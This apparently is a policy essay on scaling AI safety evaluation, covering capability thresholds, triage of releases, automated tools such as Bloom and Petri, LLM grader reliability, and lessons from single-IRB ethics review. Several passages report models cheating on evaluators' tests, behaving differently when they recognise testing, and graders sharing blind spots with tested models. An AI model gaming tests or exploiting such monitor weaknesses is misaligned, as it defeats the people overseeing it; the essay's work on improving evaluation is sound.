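AI companies already sort their own models by capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and described the CB-2 judgement as much less clear.

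A threshold is useful for sorting only if tests can show which side of it a model is on. In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse requests scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models. Planners should send a model with an inconclusive result to deeper review, because otherwise poor tests would lead to light reviews.

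Companies can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that an update did not advance the capability frontier beyond its earlier Mythos Preview. Such a comparison resembles an ethics board's expedited review of a modification and makes sense if the earlier assessment was thorough and still applies.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, shows how the second condition can fail. Anthropic did not run new evaluations for Opus 4.8, but it had rewritten the CB-2 threshold to describe a model that could replace scarce, world-leading experts, rather than one that could help people create and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the critique argues that it raised the threshold, so a model below the new one might already have reached the old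 one. A reviewer who wants to reuse an earlier verdict should therefore check whether the standard has changed, as well as the model.

Nobody has settled how large a change to a model should trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit list the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. The company would tell the auditor before changing any of them. Between reviews, software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour.

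This is a better test than the size of the update, because switching off a filter may take one line of code but could undo the protection the whole review relied on.

### Sorting ten releases

Suppose an evaluator covers one risk area and expects ten releases in a year. If a full review takes six person-months, fully reviewing all ten would take 60. Instead, the evaluator spends about a week screening each release and sorts the releases into three categories.

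| Work | Releases | Person-months each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Full review | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Short test | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| No further human review | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All work | 10 | | 23.5 |

Sorting saves 36.5 person-months, or about 60 percent. Suppose one of the four releases in the lightest category is dangerous. If a full review would catch the danger 80 percent of the time and screening only 10 percent, misclassifying it saves six person-months but raises the chance of missing the danger from 20 to 90 percent.

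The evaluator could guard against this by picking one of the four light releases at random for a full review. That would take six person-months and raise the chance of catching the dangerous model from 10 to 27.5 percent. Giving all four releases a short test would take only four person-months in total, and would also protect better if a short test catches the danger 40 percent of the time. But repeating the random full review every year would gradually show how often screening goes wrong.

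The detection rates are invented, and real evaluators seldom know theirs. But the example shows why doubtful cases should go to a heavier category. One extra short test takes a person-month, which is a small loss compared with the harm a dangerous release could do. Who does the screening also matters. Researchers are not supposed to exempt their own studies, yet AI companies usually decide for themselves which models need new tests.

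### How automated evaluation works

Software can reduce the work in each category. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that automates most of an evaluation:

1. A researcher describes a behaviour to measure, such as going along with a user's delusions. An AI model turns the description into a fuller account of what to look for.
2. A model writes test scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
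3. A model plays the user and imitates any software tools while the tested model responds. Many of these conversations run at once.
4. A judge model reads each transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. Another model then summarises the whole set.
5. People read a sample of transcripts, compare their scores with the judge's and correct the instructions if necessary.

Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, and their main result is the proportion of transcripts that score at least 7. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, producing 19,200 transcripts. The whole exercise took a few days. At 15 minutes per transcript, a person would need 4,800 hours, or 120 working weeks, to read them all.

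To check that Bloom worked, its developers gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the normal ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

Bloom measures behaviours that a researcher has already named, while Petri, an earlier Anthropic tool, explores more widely. According to hugobowne's summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic runs 2,300 Petri-style sessions on each model and scores them on about 30 aspects of behaviour. People wrote the roughly 1,150 scenario descriptions used in those sessions. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026, so outside evaluators who use it no longer depend on an AI developer to maintain their test.

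### Do automated graders agree with people?

The Bloom study compared 11 judge models with human scorers on 40 transcripts. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, and the next best had 0.75. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions using those two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each.

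Studies from 2026 vary more. *ClawTrack* (2026) used an automated grader to score how AI agents went about their tasks, and *LongDS-Bench* (2026) used one to mark answers to long data-analysis problems. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) used graders for brain-imaging research, *ATOD* (2026) for conversations with a task assistant, and *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) for a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. Several report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

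| Study | Agreement with people | Where the grader differed |
|---|---|---|
| *ClawTrack* | Kappa 0.85 (0.87 among the people) | Lower on whether an agent had checked its results properly |
| *LongDS-Bench* | 93%, kappa 0.86 | Passed 22 wrong answers and failed 9 right ones |
| *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* | 96%, kappa 0.94 | Slightly too strict |
| *ATOD* | 94% | 82% on whether unprompted help was useful |
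| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Kappa 0.40 on use of sources, 0.14 on correctness | Too lenient on correctness |

Graders do better on questions with clear answers than on matters of judgement, although the low score for correctness in *Unjamming Deferrals* shows that they can do badly even on a factual question. None of these five studies tested a frontier model for dangerous behaviour. An evaluator therefore has to check the grader again for each new kind of test.

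If a grader is consistently too generous, a human sample can correct the average:

corrected average = automated average for all transcripts + average of (human score − automated score) in the sample

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the grader's correctness scores averaged 1.442 out of 2 and people's averaged 1.240, so the correction would be −0.202. This fixes only the average and doesn't identify which answers the grader got wrong. In a safety test, one missed transcript may matter more than the average.

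A random sample can also easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of Bloom's 19,200 transcripts showed a dangerous behaviour and the grader missed a tenth of those. The roughly 19,000 transcripts marked safe would include about 19 dangerous ones. A random sample of 272 transcripts marked safe, the sample size in the brain-imaging study, would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of them. People should therefore also read borderline cases and test the grader on transcripts known to contain the behaviour.

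Software can help reviewers choose which transcripts to read. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. CAISI, the American government institute, says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that AI tools helped it find cases where models had cheated on its tests. It worked with AISI and others on a method for building such tools, in which evaluators repeatedly check what a tool flags and adjust the tool.

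### What automated tests cost

Running a test can be cheap compared with an evaluator's time. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* cites a long AISI cyberattack exercise in which the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. Ten such runs would cost about $800 and could run in parallel overnight.

Costs rise when evaluators repeat hundreds of long tasks. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a task once the result is precise enough. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without changing the scores. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find. Evaluators who had planned only a few runs would save less.

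Some of the savings should go into longer test runs. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that limiting compute can make AI agents look less capable than they are. An evaluator who cuts costs by stopping every agent early may approve a model that could have completed a dangerous task with more time.

### What still takes scarce people

Researchers still have to choose what an automated tool tests. Bloom could give a model low scores for every behaviour on a researcher's list and still miss a serious fault that nobody had thought to include. A low score may also mean that the model running the test was weak. In one Bloom experiment, GPT-5 ran the conversations and barely brought out a trait that Claude Opus 4.1 revealed clearly.

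People also have to make the tests realistic, since a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that the share of Petri's coding tests that could pass for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent when the researchers supplied real instructions, tools and code. An outside evaluator would need the company to provide such material.

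Ambiguous behaviour needs human judgement as well. Bloom's judge and the human scorers agreed most at the ends of the scale, and their few large disagreements involved highly technical transcripts or borderline behaviour. Such cases take an expert longest. Automation can handle the easy cases, but the average case that reaches a person will then be harder.

The hardest problem is deciding whether to trust a grader that may share the tested model's faults. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest when a model grades itself or a closely related model. The evidence that judges favour such models is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used three judge models and found no strong sign that they favoured their own model families. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent favouritism is ordinary error on hard questions, because judges also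 make mistakes on these questions when another model wrote the answer.

Shared blind spots are a bigger concern, and using a grader from another company may not remove them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, even with several judges, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

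Suppose three graders each miss 10 percent of dangerous transcripts. All three would miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same ones. To estimate which is closer to the truth, evaluators need people to check transcripts that all the graders passed.

These limits cap how much capacity automation can add. The present workforce could finish about 150 full reviews a year at six person-months each. If running and grading tests took two of those six months and software did all of that work, the same people could finish 225. Any further gain would have to come from shortening the four months spent designing tests, interpreting results and dealing with the company.

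## One central reviewer or many: the evidence from single-IRB rules

Sorting and automation make each review shorter. Planners can also look for reviews that repeat work another reviewer has already done. US ethics review had so much of this duplication that federal rules now require a single board for most multi-site studies that receive federal money. Studies of the change are few and mostly small, but they give a fair idea of when central review reduces the total work and when it only shifts it elsewhere.

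### From encouragement to requirement

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), set up a central board in 2001 to review its large cancer trials. In 2006 the FDA published guidance that encouraged central review of multi-site trials. In 2010 Jerry Menikoff argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that duplicate review might be an ethical problem as well as a waste of time, because each board may assume that the others are watching for danger. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, which recounts this history, adds that local boards still varied in their willingness to defer to another board's review.

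Since 25 January 2018, NIH has required a single IRB for most of the multi-site research it funds. The agencies that follow the Common Rule published a similar requirement in the Federal Register (2017), and institutions had to comply from January 2020. NIH's policy covers studies in which every site follows the same protocol, while the Common Rule requirement covers "cooperative research", which may include a study where one site enrols participants and another only analyses their scans.

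The FDA does not yet require single-IRB review. Its *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed that every US institution in an FDA-regulated multi-site study rely on one board, with some exceptions. According to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*, the agency had expected to issue the final rule in January 2026. In June 2026 the US health department (HHS) launched a programme to speed up clinical research, and its *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) promised "significant IRB reform". But *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists the single-IRB requirement only as a "potential rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that formal rulemaking can take more than a year. As of mid-2026, a company running a trial without federal money could still use separate boards.

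In its analysis of the 2022 proposal for central review, the FDA expected the rule to cost state and local governments or the private sector at least $165 million in at least one year.

### Studies in which central review was faster

The most detailed American evidence concerns the NCI's board. Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner (2009), in *Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)*, presented a survey of research staff and IRB staff at sites that used the board and sites that did not. The questions were about the adult cancer trial each site had most recently approved. Replies came from 300 of 498 research staff and 50 of 120 boards.

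Sites that used the central board got approval 34 days sooner, counting from the day research staff started the paperwork. Research staff spent 6.1 fewer hours on each new study. IRB staff spent 2.3 fewer hours, although that difference could easily be chance. Less expensive staff handled the reviews, and very long reviews were rarer. The survey found no significant difference for continuing reviews or amendments.

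Sites chose whether to join, so some of the gap may have existed before the central board did. Respondents also reported their own hours, and many invitees did not reply.

Mooney and colleagues valued the savings at $717 per initial review. In 2008, sites used the board for about 148 initial reviews a month, which saved about $106,000, but the board cost about $160,000 a month to run. The net cost was about $55,000 a month. To break even, the board would have needed about 223 initial reviews a month, about 50% more than it had. This calculation leaves out the value of faster and more predictable approval, which may have been worth the money to patients waiting for a trial.

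The 34 days also appear to leave out the central board's own review. Until 2009, the board had to approve a trial before it opened anywhere, and hospitals could start their paperwork only after that approval. The board's median approval time was 157 days in 2007 and 95.5 days in 2008. A hospital could therefore finish its part a month sooner while the trial started later. The delay also affected hospitals that did not use the central board, and the NCI changed its procedure partly to let them start earlier.

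From May 2009, the central review ran in parallel with the other steps before a trial opens. The NCI, the board and the research groups agreed on deadlines in advance, and the trial's lead investigator and statistician could answer questions during the board's meeting. The median for the first nine trials fell to 45 days, so better scheduling saved the central board more days than sites saved by using it. The board approved six of the nine trials before they opened and the other three 17 to 37 days after.

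*Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* (Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) reports a later pilot within INVESTED, a trial comparing two flu vaccines in people with heart disease. The pilot followed 13 sites that handed their review to another institution's board and one that kept its own.

| | 13 sites that relied on another board | One site that did not | Published averages |
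|---|---|---|---|
| Mean days to IRB approval | 81 | 121 | 103 |
| Mean days to first participant | 126 | 149 | 169 |

Vardeny and colleagues acknowledge that one site cannot serve as a control group. The published averages come from other trials. The pilot cost more than the estimated price of local review. Just under half of those involved said they were satisfied or very satisfied.

*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* found that sites in the large heart trials it covered took nearly nine months to start up, measured from first contact to first participant. Saving 40 days, the most the INVESTED figures suggest, would shorten that by about 15 percent. The study concluded that central boards may make start-up more efficient, but it could not adjust for local boards that met only at intervals.

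A central board can also run short of reviewers. StrokeNet, an NIH-funded network for stroke trials, uses the University of Cincinnati's IRB as its central board. In 2020 the network added an independent IRB to expand review capacity, because a public university can struggle to hire quickly when its workload grows. The independent board now oversees four of the network's main trials and one smaller study.

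Cincinnati also found that a central board did not need to do some of its work. In a sample of ten sites from one trial, 29 of the 48 changes it approved concerned only local personnel. Sites now check most of their own staff, and the board checks only lead investigators and people with a conflict of interest.

### A European study in which local review was faster

The best-known evidence against central review comes from CENTER-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury in which ethics boards across Europe reviewed the same protocol. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, collected the paperwork from 66 centres in 18 countries. Approval took a median of 138 days where a central board reviewed the protocol first and 50 days where only a local board did.

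| Route to approval | Centres with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Local board only | 10 | 50 |
| Central board, whose approval covered the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central board, then a local check, mainly of feasibility | 15 | 104 |
| Central board, then extensive local review | 17 | 189 |

Countries that added an extensive local review to the central one took about twice as long as those that accepted the central decision (189 days compared with 98). This difference matters most to a planner, because those countries had a central board but kept most of the duplication. Even a light local check could cause long delays. In the UK, where the local check mainly concerned feasibility, approval took between 58 and 535 days.

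The evidence that local boards are faster in general is weaker. Only ten local centres had usable data, and boards in Serbia and Romania approved the study in one day. Without those two, the local median would be about 60 days, still well below 138 days. But no country used both systems, so the comparison is partly between countries, with Spain and Lithuania on one side and Germany and Italy on the other.

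The 98-day median is also fragile, because the 16 centres in that row depended on only five national decisions, which took from 75 days in Finland to 233 in Norway. Seven of the centres were French and shared one approval that took 98 days, so the row's median is the French result. In Norway, researchers took two-thirds of the 233 days to answer the board's questions, and the board itself took about 77 days.

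Local reviews can run at the same time, so a country can get fast approval while using many more hours of reviewers' work. Spain's four centres needed four reviews, while France's seven centres needed only one among them.

Central boards asked more questions, and 73 percent of centres went through extra rounds of review after central submission, compared with 20 percent after local submission. The central boards may have been more thorough, or they may have needed explanations that a local board would not. No board rejected the study, and Timmers and colleagues did not compare how well central and local review protected participants.

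### Work that moves to someone else

American institutions ran into a similar problem after 2018. In March 2022 the people who run SMART IRB, a federally funded programme that helps institutions share reviews, invited 63 others to a workshop on what was going wrong. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion. The workshop gathered opinions, not measurements, but its organisers had good reason to want single review to succeed, which makes their criticisms more credible.

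Much of the work had moved to research teams. The lead researcher's staff now relayed messages between the reviewing board and every site, often without training or funding for this work. Their submissions arrived late or incomplete, and the board sent them back. Researchers at the other sites often had to complete two applications, one for the reviewing board and one for their own institution.

Most relying institutions still carried out some internal review, and a few repeated nearly everything. They did some of this because an institution remains responsible for research on its premises and must know whether its pharmacy can handle a drug and whether its staff are competent. Other committees, such as those for radiation safety, also often use the same electronic system as the IRB, which makes their work hard to separate from the IRB's. But participants felt strongly that many institutions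 reviewed more than they needed to.

Several trials show the effect on timetables:

- In ADAPTABLE, a trial of aspirin doses, the leaders planned for one central board. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* reports that many sites could not fully hand over their review, because their rules differed and the agreements between institutions were incomplete.
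- A trial on widening the biomedical workforce started two months late because single-IRB approval took longer than expected. According to *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic*, one institution asked for a change after it had already handed over its review, which held up recruitment there for seven weeks. The reviewing board at the University of Pittsburgh later sent out partly completed forms, which reduced delays from errors.
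- In a trial of a children's medical device, the first institution to use a shared review took 11 months to get approval. Later ones averaged one month, *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* found.

The children's trial suggests that much of the burden comes at the start. A planner who judged the arrangement by its first site would have abandoned it, even though later sites added very little to that burden.

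### No baseline to compare against

Five years after NIH's policy took effect, nobody knew whether it routinely helped studies start sooner. NIH had paid for advice on how to find out, which the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative published as *Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (2019), 20 months after the policy began. Yet Green and colleagues, three of them from Harvard's clinical research centre, Harvard Catalyst, wrote in 2023 that institutions still lacked the systems to track the right measures. The INVESTED pilot had to compare its actual costs with estimates because no one had established what local review cost before.

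AI planners can avoid this mistake with little effort. Nobody can measure the old arrangement once it has gone, so before any government or company starts to rely on someone else's tests, it should record the hours it spends on its own, the dates each step begins and ends, and the hours it spends reading other people's results.

### When central review saves work

Central review can help one study and burden another, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a study has *n* sites, and each site's board would need *r* hours to review the study separately. A central board would need *R* hours, and each site would still have *a* hours of work, such as paperwork and local checks.

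separate reviews = n × r

central review = R + n × a

Central review takes fewer hours when R + n × a is less than n × r. Rearranged, that gives:

n > R / (r − a)

Suppose a separate review takes 20 hours per site, while a central review takes 40 hours because it has to cover every site's circumstances, and still leaves each site with 8 hours of work. Central review then saves each site 12 hours, so it reduces the total time only if there are at least four sites. With three sites, the 40-hour central review and the remaining site work take 64 hours instead of 60. With four, they take 72 instead of 80.

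The result depends heavily on *a*, the work left at each site. In the table, *R* stays at 40 hours and *r* at 20, so separate reviews at ten sites would take 200 hours.

| Hours left at each site | Central review saves time from | Total hours with ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 sites | 80 |
| 8 | 4 sites | 120 |
| 16 | 11 sites | 200 |
| 20 | Never | 240 |

In the last row, relying institutions repeat the whole review. Adding sites cannot offset this duplication, because each one adds as much work as it saves.

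For large studies, reducing the work at each site saves far more time than speeding up the central board. With 50 sites and the original figures, central review takes 440 hours. Halving the work at each site would save 200 of those hours, compared with 20 for halving the central board's work. Pittsburgh was therefore right to target site work with its partly completed forms.

The formula also fits the complaint that single review isn't worthwhile for low-risk studies. Most institutions complete an expedited review in under two weeks. If such a review takes four hours per site, reliance paperwork takes three hours per site, and the central review takes eight hours in total, single review saves time only when a study has at least nine sites. Participants in the 2022 workshop wanted exceptions for low-risk studies.

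The NCI's finances follow the same pattern. The fixed cost is $160,000 a month, and each use saves $717. In general, a central reviewer needs enough business to cover its fixed costs.

The total doesn't show how the work is distributed. If ten sites each still have eight hours of work under central review, the total falls from 200 hours to 120. But if one of the ten institutions runs the central board, its share rises from 20 hours to 48. It needs more staff even though the system as a whole needs fewer, as StrokeNet found. The formula also doesn't measure delay, since separate boards can work at the same time while a queue at a central board holds up every site.

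### Where AI evaluators repeat each other's work

In AI evaluation, *n* is the number of bodies that want the same question answered about the same model. Suppose four governments each want a full test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If each test takes six person-months, as assumed earlier for a fuller review, four separate tests take 24.

If one government's institute does the test for all four, it might need eight person-months, because it has to document its methods for the others. If each government then spends one person-month checking that the result meets its needs, the total is 12 person-months, compared with 24 if each ran the test itself. Sharing would save time even with only two governments. With four, the 12 person-months saved would be enough for two more full reviews, which matters because specialists in this field are especially scarce.

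The saving disappears if the other governments cannot see the evidence. If the developer had redacted the details and each of them had to repeat key tests, spending four months instead of one, the total would be back to 24. Giving evaluators the right to share unredacted results with other reviewers may therefore increase capacity more than making a test faster would.

Centralising saves much less labour when each model needs its own review. The middle case for demand has 160 reviews a year, with one reviewer for each model and risk area. No review is duplicated, so appointing a single national evaluator would leave the total at 160. The high case has two reviewers for each area, and removing one would cut 2,000 reviews to 1,000. But the second reviewer is there to check the first, and that check would be lost.

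One evaluator covering many models can still save time by reusing its tests. Suppose a set of tests takes 12 person-months to build and another 4 to run and interpret for each model. The table compares three ways to cover ten models.

| Arrangement | Building or learning the tests | Testing ten models | Total person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Five evaluators, each with its own tests | 60 | 40 | 100 |
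| Five evaluators sharing one set of tests | 17 | 40 | 57 |

In the last row, one team builds the tests and each of the five spends a month learning to use them. Sharing the tests gets about 90 percent of the saving without a central body. Evaluators already do some of this with open tools such as Petri. But a flaw in the shared tests would affect all ten reviews, and wider sharing makes test questions more likely to leak into a model's training data. Evaluators could keep a small private set of tests alongside the shared ones.

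Concentrating reviews in fewer bodies also gives each body more practice. The ethics boards with very few cases in 1998 struggled to judge how risky a study was compared with others. An AI evaluator that tests one model a year may have the same difficulty, however good its tools are.

Reviews of company practice suit central review better than most model tests do. One developer may need an independent assessor under the White House Accord, outside evaluation under the EU code, and assurance for large customers. All three reviews may cover who can reach the model's weights and what happens when a monitor flags something. A single audit that met the strictest requirements could serve for all three, provided it was accepted for each.

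### Sharing results without a single central body

A system can avoid duplicate reviews without sending everything to one reviewer. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes an arrangement in which each institution signs a standard agreement once. Any of them can then review a study for any of the others without negotiating new terms. More than 1,300 institutions have joined SMART IRB. For AI, the equivalent would be mutual recognition, in which governments, customers or evaluators agree in advance to accept one another's test results.

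The choice between mutual recognition and a single central body turns on several practical differences:

| | One central body | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | One set | Each reviewer may keep its own |
| Overload | Affects every case | Others can take some cases |
| Company secrets | Fewer organisations hold them | More organisations may need access |
| A reviewer's mistake | Can affect every model | Can affect the models that reviewer handled |
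| Closure or suspension | Stops all reviews | Stops one reviewer's work |

Closure can stop many studies at once. Regulators suspended about 2,400 protocols at Johns Hopkins because the university's review boards had failed together. Overload is a more common danger, and a single AI evaluator with too much work would probably review every model less thoroughly.

The weakness of mutual recognition is that members keep their own procedures. Green and colleagues note, for example, that one institution may require researchers to report a serious unexpected problem within 24 hours, another within five business days and a third within ten calendar days. Staff have to learn each reviewing board's rules. SMART IRB has published guidance on common procedures, but many institutions have been slow to adopt it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members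 work together on evaluation methods, could help governments agree on common methods before each builds its own system.

Signing agreements takes time as well. StrokeNet's first sites took a median of 27 days to sign in 2014. When the network replaced its agreement in 2022 and 2023, sites took more than 100 days on average, partly because contact details were out of date and nobody felt any urgency. An evaluator with ten working days to test a model cannot leave such an agreement until the model arrives.

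An agreement between AI evaluators or governments would have to cover at least these points:

- which version of the model the evaluator tested, with which safeguards, and what changes would make the result out of date
- which tests the evaluator ran itself and which results it took from the developer
- which unredacted evidence the other parties may read
- what each party will still check for itself, and how long that should take
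- how quickly a party must tell the others about a new incident

In both European and American ethics review, institutions that rely on another body's review tend to keep doing their own checks, so how much work central review saves depends on how much they still check. A planner of third-party AI evaluation could ask each party to record its hours and explain any test it repeats.

For most frontier testing, mutual recognition among several capable evaluators looks like the better choice at present. It reduces duplication without making every review depend on one organisation's staff. Classified tests are an exception, because few people are allowed to see the details of a cyber or weapons test that draws on intelligence. A single government body may be the only practical reviewer for these tests.

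Relying on one reviewer removes a chance to catch mistakes. If four governments test a model separately, the fourth may find a problem the others missed, but if three of them simply accept the first one's result, they also accept any errors in it. Menikoff's argument points the other way, since four reviewers may each take less care if they expect the others to find any problem. There is no reliable estimate of either effect. A sensible precaution is to have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of shared reviews in full. Repeating one in five would add about 20 percent to the cost of the original tests.

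### What local reviewers know

Members of local ethics boards think central review loses local knowledge. In the interviews behind *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, every interviewee preferred local review. They said they knew the patients, including especially vulnerable ones, and knew which researchers had a good record. They were defending their own work, but many also recognised problems with local boards.

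People who favour single review accept part of the argument against it. Green and colleagues note that a central board may approve something that breaks a state's law, or may not notice that one hospital's standard treatment is unusual at another. The reviewing board asks sites for such information, but there is little agreement on what to ask, and sites sometimes leave out what matters. Emergency research without patients' consent is even harder to review centrally, because the researchers must consult the local community and a distant board cannot easily take part.

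How much local knowledge matters in AI evaluation depends on the risk. A model's instructions for growing a pathogen are equally accurate in London and Tokyo, so one good test can serve both governments. Local knowledge matters more for manipulation, because a model that refuses to write election propaganda in English may write it in another language, and an evaluator who does not read that language will miss it. Cyber risk falls in between. A model can find the same software flaw wherever it is used, but the damage depends on which systems a country uses.

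Evaluators also get to know particular companies, much as local boards get to know researchers. A team that has worked inside a developer learns which of the developer's internal tests are reliable and whom to ask about a surprising result. A central body that rotated its staff among companies would lose some of this knowledge, though the newcomers might be less inclined to give a company the benefit of the doubt.

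Customers have the most local knowledge. A hospital that connects a model to patient records creates risks that no test of the model alone can measure. It should accept the shared test result on biological weapons and spend its time testing what the model does with those records.

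## Who pays for and who chooses the reviewer

Before a government or institution accepts another body's review, it needs to know who chose and paid the reviewer. In US ethics review, much of the extra capacity came from independent IRBs, which earn their income from the studies they review. AI companies already choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them, so the history of these boards shows what a larger market in AI evaluation might do.

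### The growth of independent boards

Independent boards made up only 2 percent of the roughly 2,300 US research ethics boards that GAO counted in 2021, but they reviewed 48 percent of investigational drug research that year, up from 25 percent in 2012. University boards reviewed 42 percent in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the rise in the independent boards' share, because universities and hospitals restricted their own research in 2020 and 2021.

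Several changes sent more work to independent boards. Drug companies were paying for more trials and wanted quick decisions. Federal policy first encouraged and later often required a single board for each multi-site study. Regulators also made clear that an institution would not be liable if an outside board broke the rules in its review.

The profits attracted private equity firms, which bought boards and merged them. WCG began in 2012 as a merger of two boards and later acquired four more. Advarra began in 2017 as a merger of two boards that had already absorbed six others, and later acquired three more. Together, the two companies absorbed 17 boards. GAO found 31 organisations registered as running independent boards in April 2021, but estimated that only 19 were still running them at the time of its review.

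GAO calculated the combined share of WCG and Advarra from an FDA database in which researchers name the board that reviewed their drug trial. The two companies handled about 92 percent of the 2021 research that went to independent boards. Independent boards reviewed 48 percent of all the drug research in the database, so the two companies reviewed about 44 percent of it, slightly more than all university boards combined.

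The market added capacity while the number of separate organisations fell. If WCG and Advarra were the same size, a suspension of either would affect more than a fifth of this research. A planner buying AI evaluation capacity should therefore count organisations as well as reviews.

### Shopping for a lenient or fast board

A sponsor that dislikes one board's decision may be able to hire another. *The Emergence of Independent Boards*, a companion to the Inspector General's main 1998 report, described this "IRB shopping". The second board might never learn that the first had objected. The risk was greatest at independent boards, because nearly all the studies they reviewed had no federal funding and their sponsors could choose a board freely. Some of these boards wanted the government to make sponsors disclose earlier reviews.

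The investigators did not measure how often board shopping happened. Speed gave sponsors an innocent reason to prefer independent boards, which reported taking about 11 days to decide on a new study, compared with 37 at the academic centres. Independent boards paid their members and met more often, in one case four times a week. Their officials also said that commercial sponsors tended to submit well-prepared protocols, so a quick approval was not necessarily careless.

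Shopping can weaken protection even if no board lowers its standards. Suppose each board has a chance *p* of approving a badly flawed study, the boards decide independently, and the sponsor can try *k* of them:

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 20 percent, a sponsor that can try three boards has a 49 percent chance of approval, and one that can try five has a 67 percent chance. One advantage of mergers is that they reduce the number of boards a sponsor can try. Disclosing earlier reviews would help without reducing capacity, because the next board would know which faults to look for.

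### Should researchers choose their own board?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants federally funded researchers to be free to choose an outside review board, and their institutions to accept its decision. Universities usually pay for their boards out of overheads, and IFP wants the cost to appear in each study's budget so that researchers can compare prices. It expects boards to improve if they have to compete. To protect quality, it suggests increasing federal inspections and limiting the choice to accredited boards.

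IFP's evidence is mainly about speed and price. IFP compared review times at one veterans' medical centre between 2009 and 2011 with those published by BRANY, an independent board, and BRANY was faster. Three independent boards and 44 universities charged industry sponsors similar fees.

IFP also describes a rare-disease study that used only stored samples but took two and a half years to get approval at the researcher's own institution. An independent board that read an anonymised description said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the determination would have cost $1,105 and taken about seven days.

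That case is extreme, and one medical centre cannot represent all institutional boards. GAO's figures point the same way but come from very few boards. Two independent boards reported about three weeks from submission to approval, and two affiliated with institutions reported about 18 weeks. Independent boards are probably faster, but this evidence doesn't show by how much, or how well they protect participants.

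Critics fear that boards will try to please the sponsors who pay them. Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed might distract boards backed by private equity from possible harm to participants. Three thought that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study to satisfy a client. These are informed opinions, but GAO had no data on outcomes to test them. An independent board approved a fictitious device in an undercover test, which shows that such boards can fail but doesn't show that university boards are safer.

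University boards also have conflicts of interest, since their employers want grants and prestige. IFP cites the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a 1999 gene therapy trial. The lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the university depended on that company for research funding. GAO cites a 2015 survey in which a quarter of the academic board members with conflicts of interest said they had voted on a study where they had a conflict.

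Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample barred people involved in the company's business operations from serving as members, and some also barred members from owning shares in the company. Federal rules do not require boards to manage conflicts of interest at the organisational level, and some experts told GAO that there was little evidence that such practices improved decisions.

IFP argues that careless review would be a losing strategy because a failed federal audit could put a board out of business. That threat is currently weak, since the Office for Human Research Protections aims for only three or four routine inspections a year and the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds.

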